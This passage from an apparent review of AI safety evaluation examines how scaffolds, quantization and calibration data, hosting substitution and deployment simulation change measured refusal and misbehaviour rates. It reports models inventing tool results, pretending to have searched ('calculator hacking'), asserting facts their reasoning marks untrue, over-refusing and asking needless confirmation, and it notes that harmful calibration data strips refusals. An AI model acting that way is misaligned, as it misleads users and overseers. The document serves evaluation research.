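- **BBQ** contains questions about people from different social groups. The safe answer is the correct one, which is "unknown" when the passage doesn't settle the question.
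- **TruthfulQA** asks models to choose a true statement over common misconceptions.
- **A sycophancy test** presents a user with stated opinions. The safe answer is the one that doesn't defer to them.
- **XSTest and OR-Bench**, combined into one benchmark, contain 375 harmless requests that a model should answer and 125 harmful ones that it should refuse.

Each model answered the same items directly and through three scaffolds, and Gringras analysed 60,112 scored responses:

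| Configuration | How it works | Safe responses | Difference from direct call (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | One call to the model | 75.9% | – |
| ReAct | The model reasons and can use simple tools, for up to five rounds | 75.1% | −0.8 points (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Multi-agent | A second call criticises the answer, and the model may revise it once | 75.0% | −0.8 points (−1.5 to −0.2) |
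| Map-reduce | The model splits the task, separate calls answer the parts, and a last call combines them | 68.6% | −7.3 points (−8.1 to −6.4) |

Before collecting the data, Gringras set a margin of two percentage points for calling a scaffold equivalent to a direct call. The equivalence test required the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie inside this margin, and ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold passed. An ordinary significance test, by contrast, can miss a real difference because the study is too small.

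The ReAct result is weak evidence about agents that browse the web or run programs. The ReAct scaffold's tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search within the prompt, and it called the model again only after a tool call. About three quarters of its runs contained no tool calls, so they were close to direct calls to the model with a longer prompt. Gringras notes that all three scaffolds were plain defaults rather than production systems.

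The averages also hide differences between benchmarks. Only four of the eight single-benchmark comparisons for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold passed the equivalence test. The multi-agent scaffold raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.1 points but lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passage contained the answer.

The wording of the scaffold's own prompts probably explains much of that loss. In a follow-up on 300 BBQ questions, Gringras kept the number of calls at four and varied how forcefully the prompts instructed models to check for bias. Minimal wording changed accuracy by less than four points in every model. Aggressive wording lowered it in all six, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mistral Large 2. Even when the passage settled the question, the rate of "unknown" answers rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. The aggressive wording made models more cautious whether or not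 caution was right, as a system prompt that favours refusing does.

Map-reduce had the opposite effect on refusals. It raised the score on XSTest and OR-Bench by 8.4 points, but three quarters of those requests are harmless, so a model can score higher by refusing less often, without becoming safer. Unnecessary refusals fell from 30.9% to 17.2%. These averages imply that refusals of harmful requests also fell, from about 91% to 83%. Discriminability would then have barely changed (from about 1.8 to 1.9), while the criterion would have risen from about −0.4 to 0.

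### Answer options that disappear on the way

Map-reduce lowered scores most on two multiple-choice benchmarks, TruthfulQA (by 19.3 points) and BBQ (by about 8). The scaffold first prompts the model to divide a question into parts, then sends each part to a worker, a separate call that receives only that part. The model usually left out the answer options when it wrote the parts. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs, half of which began with options in the question, and found signs of the options in only eight of 423 worker inputs. The last call received the original question and its options, but it also received answers from workers that had not been given the options.

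Gringras checked this explanation by adding the answer options to every worker's prompt and rerunning 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five models. Opus 4.6 had answered 189 safely in a direct call and 157 through map-reduce. With the options restored, it answered 186 safely, recovering 91% of the loss. DeepSeek V3.2 recovered 66%, Mistral Large 2 63%, GPT-5.2 40% and Llama 4 none. The new prompts were also longer and included an instruction to consider the options, so the recovery may not be due to the options alone.

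A separate experiment measured how much answer format matters when no information is lost. Five models received 220 questions in two versions, with options and without:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Free answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 point |
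| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

These gaps come from how the model was measured. The same weights produced both scores on the same questions, so the model did not become safer when the answer options were removed. Scoring also differed between the versions, since a program read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version and an LLM judge assessed the free answers. A lenient judge would raise the free-answer score even if the model's opinions were identical, and Zhang's experiment with judge instructions shows how much wording alone can change a judge's results. Gringras therefore attributes each gap to the whole procedure and recommends reporting both formats.

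The free-answer version is closer to ordinary use, since few people give a chat assistant lettered options when they ask for its opinion. But its 53.3% result does not predict how often an assistant will resist flattery, because both the questions and the judge came from the test.

For the same reason, the 7.3-point loss is not an estimate of harm to users. It applies to anyone who runs these benchmarks through this scaffold, but a user's open question has no answer options for the scaffold to drop. The scaffold could still drop other information. If someone mentions taking blood thinners and later asks which painkiller to buy, a worker that receives only the painkiller question can't warn them of a dangerous combination.

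Whether this happens depends on the details of the software. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek V3.2's score fell 28 points with the map-reduce scaffold that Gringras built, but only four with a version in LangChain, a widely used toolkit, that showed the original question to every worker. The label "map-reduce" on a test report therefore does not fully identify the configuration.

### Models that move in opposite directions

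On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce appeared to have almost no effect on average. The results for individual models were very different:

| Model | Safe answers, direct call | Safe answers, map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 points |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 points |
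| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 points |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 points |

(The table leaves out Gemini 3 Pro because a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered those requests.)

The effect of the configuration depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. A company therefore cannot take the average effect of a scaffold from published research and subtract it from its own model's score. It also cannot assume that the best model in a direct call will be the best in other configurations. Opus 4.6 ranked first of the five in a direct call and third with map-reduce.

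One possible cause is that the model, when it divided a question into parts, sometimes copied the user's stated politics or opinions into them. Llama 4 did this for 26% of questions and Opus 4.6 for 50%. Opus gave a safe answer to 18.7% of the questions where it had copied these details and 46.0% of the others. Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the two groups of questions may differ in other ways.

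Opus 4.6 also helped build the study's software, and Gringras says this conflict calls for independent replication with a pipeline built using another model. Excluding Opus from the results reduces the average loss from map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6, and the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. Some of Opus's loss also comes from scoring, because with map-reduce the program could not read 5.7% of its multiple-choice answers and counted them as unsafe. Leaving out unreadable answers reduces Opus's loss on the three multiple-choice benchmarks from 14.7 points to 10.7.

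The scoring method made an even larger difference to the exploratory findings. An earlier version of the analysis used a program that identified refusals from key phrases. Compared with the LLM judge, this program would have created, reversed or overstated four of five findings. This is another reason to be cautious about the range that Helm and colleagues found with a keyword judge, especially since personas and formats change how a model phrases a refusal.

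### Variance shares and a single safety score

Gringras also calculated how much of the variation in the 60,112 safe and unsafe labels each factor explained. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1%, the model 1.5% and the scaffold 0.5%. The combination of scaffold and benchmark explained another 1.5%, and the combination of model and scaffold explained another 0.5%.

Scaffolds can have large effects on scores even though they explain little of the variation. Each response is labeled either safe or unsafe, so most of the variation lies between individual responses, and even a 7.3-point drop under one of four configurations explains only about half a percent of it. Effects in opposite directions also cancel out. For DeepSeek V3.2 on TruthfulQA, the best and worst configurations differed by 47.5 points. Benchmarks explain a large share because their average scores differ widely, with 90.8% on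 BBQ and 33.8% on sycophancy in a direct call.

A company might still want to average everything into one safety score per model. The generalizability coefficient, G, estimates how far such a score reflects lasting differences between models, as opposed to the particular benchmarks and scaffolds in the test:

G = variance between models / (variance between models + error variance)

G would be 1 if a new set of similar benchmarks and scaffolds would produce the same differences between models, and 0 if the differences came entirely from the set the testers happened to use. Gringras estimated G at 0.251. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 2.6 points for lasting differences between models and about 4.5 points for the error.

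The 95% interval for G runs from 0.000 to 0.879, mainly because the calculation compared only five models. The combined score could therefore be almost worthless or quite reliable, and Gringras concludes that nobody should base a release decision on it. The estimate also depends on which data are included, rising to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and falling to zero with the records that the main analysis excluded.

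Testing with more scaffolds and benchmarks would help, though perhaps not enough. With eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks, the projected G is 0.51. These figures cover only bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals. Gringras did not test whether scaffolds or answer formats change the results of evaluations for deception or for help with weapons.

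## Quantized copies on local machines and hosted services

Quantization rounds a model's weights, whereas sampling settings, system prompts and scaffolds leave them unchanged. A quantized copy therefore computes every response from slightly different numbers. People accept this because it saves memory. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 GB at 16 bits per weight and a little over 4 GB at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

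### How rounding works

A four-bit number can take 16 values. In a simple scheme, these are the whole numbers from −8 to 7, and each block of weights shares a scale. Suppose the scale is 0.1 and one weight is 0.234. The software divides 0.234 by 0.1 to get 2.34, rounds that to 2, and stores the 2. When the model runs, the software multiplies 2 by 0.1 and uses a weight of 0.2, which is 0.034 too low.

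The largest weight in a block usually determines the scale. A scale of 0.1 can represent weights up to 0.7. If the same block contained a weight of 2.8, the scale would have to be 0.4, and 0.234 would be rounded to 0.4. Small blocks limit this rounding error because an unusually large weight affects fewer neighbours.

Three names appear on many downloadable copies:

- **GGUF** is the file format that Ollama uses. Its labels give the approximate number of bits per weight, from Q8_0 down to Q2_K. The basic conversion needs no sample text, though some newer conversions use it.
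- **GPTQ** rounds a layer's weights in sequence. After each step, it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded, so that the layer's output on some sample text changes as little as possible.
- **AWQ** uses sample text to find which inputs to a layer tend to be large. Before rounding, it scales up the weights that multiply those inputs, so that they lose less precision.

The sample text, called calibration data, affects how GPTQ rounds the weights. Suppose a layer multiplies two inputs by weights of 0.234 and 0.34 and adds the results, and the two inputs are nearly always equal in the calibration data. Rounding each weight separately gives 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.5 instead of 0.574. GPTQ would round the first weight to 0.2 and add the missing 0.034 to the second, making it 0.374, which rounds to 0.4. The weights now add up to 0.6, which is closer to 0.574. But on text where only the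 second input is active, 0.4 is further from the original 0.34 than 0.3 is. If the calibration data contain no harmful requests, GPTQ may therefore reduce rounding error on ordinary text but increase it on harmful requests.

Harmful calibration data can do more damage. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four-bit copies of Llama 2 7B Chat made with AQLM. Attacks succeeded on 18.5% of harmful requests when the calibration data was ten harmless examples, and on 77.4% when it was ten harmful ones. However, this version of AQLM also retrains the model on the examples, and retraining on harmful examples can remove refusals even without quantization. The result is therefore stronger evidence of risk from quantization that includes retraining than from plain GPTQ or AWQ.

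### Protections outside the weights

A local copy also lacks the provider's external filters and monitoring. On a hosted service, the provider can notice someone who rephrases a blocked request fifty times, suspend the account, and replace a faulty model overnight, but it can't do any of this for a copy on a private laptop.

The missing filter may matter more than the rounding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hosted model complies with 10% of harmful requests and a filter blocks nine in ten of the resulting responses, so 1% of harmful requests succeed. If a quantized copy without the filter complies with 15%, all of those responses reach the user. The failure rate rises by 14 points, at least nine of them due to the missing filter. A test of the hosted product would therefore understate the copy's failure rate by 14 points, while a test of the original weights without a filter would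 understate it by only the five points due to rounding.

### Can quality scores replace a safety test?

People who compress a model normally check that it still writes and reasons well. If it does, they may be tempted to skip the safety test. The argument for skipping it is that rounding affects the whole model and refusing harmful requests depends on the same weights as everything else, so a copy that keeps its general quality must also keep its refusals.

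Medical researchers would call quality a surrogate endpoint, a measure used in place of the outcome that matters because it is quicker or cheaper to obtain. A surrogate can fail even if it predicts the outcome well. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, and in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. In a large trial, patients taking either of two of these drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo. A surrogate is only safe to rely on if the treatment affects the outcome entirely through it. Quality may not meet this condition because rounding a model's weights could affect refusals without affecting quality.

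Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested the argument on 51 combinations of model and format, 45 of them quantized. The six models came from four families and had at most about 7 billion weights. Each combination received 735 prompts that measured quality and 468 that measured safety. Kadadekar called a copy a "hidden danger" if its quality was no more than two percentage points below the original's but its refusal rate had fallen by at least ten points. Nine copies met this definition:

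| Model | Format | Change in quality score | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 points | −68.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
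| Qwen 2.5 7B | GGUF, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

(The quality score here is BERTScore, which compares a response's meaning with that of a reference text.)

Someone who checked only quality would have approved all nine. Seven of the nine are among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. The GGUF copies with more bits did much better. At Q5_K_M and above, no copy's refusal rate changed by more than 2.73 points when an LLM judge labelled the responses. The largest change at Q4_K_M was also 2.73 points, but one of the six Q4_K_M copies failed Kadadekar's wider safety checks.

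The losses in the table are less certain than they appear. Under the LLM judge's labels, the largest change was 56.8 points for AWQ, 51.4 for GPTQ and 8.2 for Q3_K_S, so the Q3_K_S copy would not reach the ten-point threshold. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 labels, and Kadadekar reports that its labels did not change the status of any copy in the table. No human checked the labels.

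The eight-point gains in quality are also odd, since rounding a model's weights should rarely improve it. The AWQ and GPTQ copies ran in different software from the GGUF copies, and differences in how the software formats conversations could affect both quality and refusals. The study has a single author and needs replication, particularly on larger models, which Kadadekar excludes from the conclusion.

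Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety within each model. For all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. We should expect this if quality and safety are unrelated, because six random signs all agree only about 3% of the time. The result is evidence against using quality as a surrogate for safety, but it doesn't show that the relationship really reverses from one model to another.

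Refusals may be fragile because they often depend on the first few words of a response. If the refusing word scores 0.3 higher than the complying word and rounding shifts the difference by 0.4 toward complying, the model complies at temperature 0. A shift of that size later in an essay may only replace one synonym with another, which hardly affects a quality score. However, Kadadekar's measurements of the models' internals do not confirm this explanation. The change in how spread out the first word's probabilities were did not distinguish the dangerous copies from the others.

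Kadadekar also proposes screening copies by how they word their refusals, so that fewer need a full safety test. Copies that refused less often also tended to give longer refusals with more varied openings. The screen combines four such measures into one score. It marked 23 of the 45 quantized copies as low risk, and flagged all nine hidden dangers and one near miss for a full safety test. The weights and cutoff came from the same 45 copies, so other models could need different ones. The screen also saves only a modest amount of work, because testers still have to send harmful requests to each copy and collect its responses.

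### Studies that found smaller effects

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, tested two models with 1,067 difficult safety questions. An LLM judge, which agreed with human raters on 92% of responses, labelled the share of safe responses:

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 93.1% | 84.8% |
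| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 79.5% |

The losses range from nothing to almost nine points. QUIK was the safest four-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral, so results for one model would not have shown which method was safest for the other. Five linguists rated 13.5% of the responses from a two-bit QUIP# copy of Llama unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the original. Another 6.3% of the copy's responses were gibberish or repeated text, up from 0.7% for the original.

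*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested five quantization methods on Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In most cases, the English results changed only slightly. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 requests that models should refuse, the failure rate changed by between −0.5 and +2.9 percentage points in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and method. In the other combination, an eight-bit method called SmoothQuant left Gemma producing only invalid or irrelevant text.

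The losses were larger in Korean and Arabic than in English. The share of safe responses from the GPTQ copy of Llama fell from 83.3% to 78.7% in English, from 15.2% to 6.9% in Korean and from 31.9% to 15.3% in Arabic. An English test of a quantized copy is therefore weak evidence of how safe the copy is for Korean speakers.

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to six models with between 1.7 and 9 billion weights, each run at 16, eight and four bits. Quantization never changed the share of harmful responses by more than three percentage points. At four bits, however, some models' internal activity on harmful requests shifted towards words associated with complying. This could be an early warning of failures under stronger attacks, but the researchers didn't test that.

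The results in *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) vary more between benchmarks. A four-bit copy of Qwen3 4B complied with 53.7% of deceptive requests, compared with 42.7% for the original. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, compliance rose from 14.7% to 19.0% with one four-bit method and fell to 11.0% with AWQ. Each figure comes from 300 requests, so chance could explain either SORRY-Bench difference but probably not the 11-point rise on deceptive requests.

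### Why the results disagree

Model size probably explains part of the disagreement. In Kadadekar's study, AWQ reduced refusals by about 62 points in the version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights and 23 points in the version with 3 billion. In the studies by Kharinaev, Al Hakim and their colleagues, the AWQ copy of Llama 3.1 8B lost less than four points on English tests. But size cannot explain all of the disagreement, because four-bit rounding did not make Qwen3 1.7B more harmful in the experiment by Prosvirnin and colleagues.

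Agnihotri and colleagues also tested Qwen3 1.7B and got a very different result. At four bits, its compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 56.7% to 77.6%, and its incoherent responses rose from 3% to 42%, including one that repeated the word "insinuating" over and over. Prosvirnin and colleagues used different requests, a different judge, and a four-bit format that spaces its 16 values unevenly to suit the usual distribution of weights. Knowing only that a model is Qwen3 1.7B at four bits is therefore not enough to predict its failure rate.

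The incoherent responses also show that results depend heavily on what the judge counts. A judge that looks for refusals may count nonsense as compliance. In the study by Al Hakim and colleagues, an automatic classifier labelled 100% of the broken Gemma copy's responses as successful attacks. Kadadekar's headline figures measure refusals, while Kharinaev and Prosvirnin and their colleagues assessed whether responses were harmful. A small model that stops refusing but gives useless answers would do badly on the first measure and fairly well on the second.

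Changing the judge can also change the baseline score. Agnihotri and colleagues measured the original Qwen3 4B's compliance on SORRY-Bench at 14.7% with one judge and 35.9% with another, though the set of requests also differed. The measured effect of quantization can vary between tests as well. GPTQ cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, from 76.5% to 34.7%, but raised its failure rate on Do-Not-Answer by only 0.6 points.

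Calibration data could explain some of the remaining differences. Chen and colleagues varied the calibration data while keeping the model and method fixed, but only for methods that also retrain the model, so their results don't show how much the data matter for plain GPTQ or AWQ. It is also unclear why the ranking of methods reverses between Llama and Mistral. Researchers could settle much of this by running the same quantized files through each other's benchmarks and judges.

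### Repairing a quantized copy

Chen and colleagues developed Q-resafe to restore safety lost in quantization. Its simplest version estimates which weights matter most for safety, keeps those at 16 bits and rounds the rest to four. They tested it with several sampling settings that make attacks easier. With top-p at 0.7, attacks on Llama 2 7B Chat succeeded 25.1% of the time with the original weights, 42.4% after quantization with AWQ and 25.0% with Q-resafe. For Gemma 7B, the figures were 10.4%, 17.9% and 11.1%.

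At default sampling settings, the original Llama's success rate was only 0.3%. Comparing 42.4% with that figure instead of the matched baseline would make rounding look responsible for an increase that came mostly from the sampling settings.

The full version of Q-resafe also retrains the quantized copy. The original model and the copy respond to the same prompts, and training moves the copy's responses towards the original's by changing only the weights that matter most for safety. In one experiment, updating 60% of the weights took 1.2 hours on a GPU and reduced the attack success rate from 42.2% to 1.8%. Updating only 20% reduced it to 13.9%.

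Al Hakim and colleagues also protect selected weights, choosing those that matter more for safety and fairness than for general ability. Their main version keeps 60% of the weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to four bits. This averages 11.2 bits per weight and gives up most of the memory saving. Protected copies of Llama gave safe responses to 66.1% of Korean requests, compared with 9.6% for copies made with ordinary AWQ and 15.2% for the original model. Preserving the original's weights should at best preserve its behaviour, so something else must have contributed to the gain.

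Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use the quantization step to restore refusals, which retraining a model for a new task can weaken. Their method adjusts the rounding to push the model's activity on harmful requests further from its activity on harmless ones, which it leaves nearly unchanged. After they retrained Llama 2 7B Chat on data in which 5% of the examples were harmful, the model had a harmful score of 40.4% on a set of harmful requests. Q-realign reduced the score to 7.9%, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 48.0% to 47.2%. The result is for eight-bit copies, and they tested no model with more than 9 billion weights.

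### A large model released in three formats

Some developers now publish quantized copies themselves and test them before release. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with 501 billion weights, released in 16-bit, eight-bit and four-bit versions. The four-bit version reduces the files from about 934 GiB to 274 GiB. The company ran its own safety tests on all three:

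| | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused or redirected | 88.9% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Harmless requests answered | 81.5% | 81.6% | 82.1% |

The four-bit version was calibrated on 1,000 long work sessions, mostly in software engineering. To choose a rounding method, the company compared each copy's next-word probabilities with the original's on similar sessions. With the chosen method, the copy's most likely next word matched the original's 96.8% of the time. This comparison is another surrogate, since it used few if any harmful requests, but the company then tested refusals directly.

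The result shows that four-bit rounding need not weaken refusals on average, though it could still weaken them on particular topics. It doesn't show that large models are generally safe to compress. The company rounded only Beam's many "experts", sub-networks of which only a few process each word, and left the attention layers at 16 bits. Someone who converts Beam to another four-bit format may round those layers too.

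### Do hosted services run the weights they name?

A customer of a hosting service may also receive a quantized copy without knowing it, because quantization cuts the host's costs. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the customer's problem as a statistical test of whether the responses, which are all the customer sees, come from the advertised model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built such a test. It collects several responses to each prompt from the service and from a trusted copy of the published weights, then counts the positions at which two responses contain the same token. The statistic is:

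average match within the trusted copy + average match within the service − 2 × average match between them

Suppose two responses from the same source match at 20 of 50 positions on average, but two responses from different sources match at only 14. The statistic is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If both sources ran the same model, the statistic would be close to zero. To find out whether 12 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the responses between the two groups many times, recalculating the statistic each time.

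Gao and colleagues' test typically detected 77% of known changes, such as rounding weights to four or eight bits, using about ten responses to each of 25 prompts. In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 hosted versions of four Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar each, and it flagged 11 as different from Meta's published weights. About two false alarms would be normal in 31 tests, so most of the differences were probably real.

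The test cannot show whether a service is less safe. Retraining, hidden watermarks or a wrongly applied sampling setting would also trigger it. Some hosts may also have changed their practices since 2024. Other methods are less reliable for detecting quantized copies. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites evidence that fingerprinting, which identifies a model from patterns in its responses, fails to detect them. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit could detect a four-bit copy sold as a 16-bit one, but its success depended on the model and the prompts.

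### When the original's result carries over

Quantization changes how a model responds to a given request, so reweighting the original model's test results by type of request cannot give the quantized copy's failure rate. A test of the original applies to the copy only under an added assumption, such as that the copy's failure rate for each type of request is at most two percentage points higher than the original's.

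For English requests to the models Kadadekar tested, this assumption is fairly plausible at Q5_K_M and above. It is a poor default for AWQ and GPTQ copies of small models. Testers can check it by sending the same harmful and harmless requests to the original and the copy, with the same sampling settings and judge. The number of requests depends on how small a difference they need to rule out.

Whoever publishes a quantized file can test it once for everyone who downloads it, provided that they run it with similar software and settings. Testing a few models in a given format can also support a cautious assumption about similar models in that format. But a person who makes a new copy with different calibration data has a new set of weights to test, and a customer of a hosted service can use a published result only if the host discloses which copy it runs.

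## Tests built from recorded conversations

Most of the experiments so far used requests that researchers wrote or selected because a model might fail on them. Such requests can show that a quantized copy refuses less often than the original, but not how many failures ordinary users will see. A company with a chat product can take requests from its own records instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this before releasing a model. The company replays old conversations with the new model and uses the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release.

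### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to compare two phone contracts, read the answer, and then asked which would be cheaper over two years. Deployment simulation turns this conversation into a test of GPT-5.4 in five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations. If they pick the second question, they keep everything up to and including it and delete the rest.
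2. GPT-5.4 writes a new reply to the second question. The conversation it sees still contains GPT-5.2's first answer.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers fix the judge's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and the judge, GPT-5 Thinking, labels the new replies. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
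5. After release, the same judge labels real GPT-5.4 replies under the same instructions, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The judge checked for 20 behaviours. Eleven concern content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine concern misaligned conduct, such as inventing a tool's results. The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

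The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20, 2026. GPT-5.4 was already public by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

The method simulates only one reply per conversation, so it cannot show how users would have reacted. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

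### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI already had a test made of hard prompts, which were real messages that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared this test with the simulation on 13 cases in which the real rate of some behaviour rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 cases (92%), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54%).

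Three of the hard-prompt test's six misses concerned extremism, where it predicted no change because it found no unsafe replies from any of the models. In the other ten cases, the hard-prompt test was right seven times and the simulation nine times. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard-prompt test in 16. The simulation therefore seems better at predicting direction, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

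Across 60 combinations of model and behaviour, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and the common ones stay common from one model to the next. For the 20 GPT-5.4 rates that the paper lists, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the real rates, and simply reusing GPT-5.2's rates gives 0.87. The median error is also about the same for both methods, a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

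Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this forecast of no change. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real counts. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average, and the test gave no support for the hypothesis (p = 0.66). A few behaviours largely decided the result:

| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
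|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did best on false claims about tools (top row), which tripled, and it predicted the new rate almost exactly. It did worst on calculator hacking (bottom row), in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. The simulation predicted a large fall to 17 cases per million replies, but the rate more than tripled to 352. Without calculator hacking, the simulation and the no-change forecast would have scored almost equally.

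Williams and colleagues defend the method by pointing out that many rates barely changed, which favours a forecast of no change. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation was closer than that forecast on eight. But selecting those behaviours puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage, because it must be wrong by at least that factor on every one of them. The selection also can't be made before release, when nobody knows which behaviours will change.

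The researchers also corrected two mistakes after seeing the outcomes. One was a typo that had made the no-change forecast look worse than it was, and the other had weakened the hard-prompt forecasts. After both corrections, the simulation still estimated rates better than the hard prompts did (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues say readers should not treat this result as confirmatory.

The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has a better record, but that record is based on one case. The audit would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before release. OpenAI knows of no other significant new kind of misalignment in these releases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the method misses behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages and presents it as an addition to adversarial tests.

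### Changed conversations and a changed environment

A forecast for GPT-5.4 can be wrong because people have different conversations with GPT-5.4 than they had with GPT-5.2, or because GPT-5.4 behaves differently in the simulation than in ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues separated these errors with one extra run, in which GPT-5.4 replayed its own real conversations. They could then compare three rates:

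- A, the forecast: GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations
- B, the extra run: GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.4's conversations
- C, the real rate of GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT

Only the conversations differ between A and B. Between B and C, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, and the software around the model differs. The total error is the product of the two:

C/A = (B/A) × (C/B)

In a selection diagram, the changed conversations would be a mark on the request, and the changed software would be a mark on the response. Reweighting can in principle correct for the change in conversations, but not for the change in software.

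The changed software caused the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the ChatGPT environment, the worst remaining error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the test's sampling pipeline differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this. Tools such as web search are a harder problem, because their results change from day to day.

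This is strong evidence that small differences in configuration matter. OpenAI had the right weights, real conversations and full knowledge of its own product, but it still underestimated one behaviour by a large factor because it ran the model in slightly different software. A tester who runs an open model on a university server and applies the result to the same model on a laptop knows much less about how the two setups differ.

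The two errors can also cancel out. If changed conversations halve a rate and changed software doubles it, the forecast will look perfect but may fail badly for the next model. The extra run is therefore useful even when a forecast is right.

The conversation error was modest, which partly addresses Mukundan and colleagues' concern that old conversations may misrepresent future ones. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, this mismatch mattered less than the software did. However, these are closely related models in the same product, and Williams and colleagues do not claim that the result would hold after a large change in what a model can do.

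Recent conversations may give better forecasts than a sample spread over several months. The rate of the typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may have come from OpenAI's updates to the system prompt during the same periods. A forecast for "GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT" is therefore a forecast for a configuration that changes.

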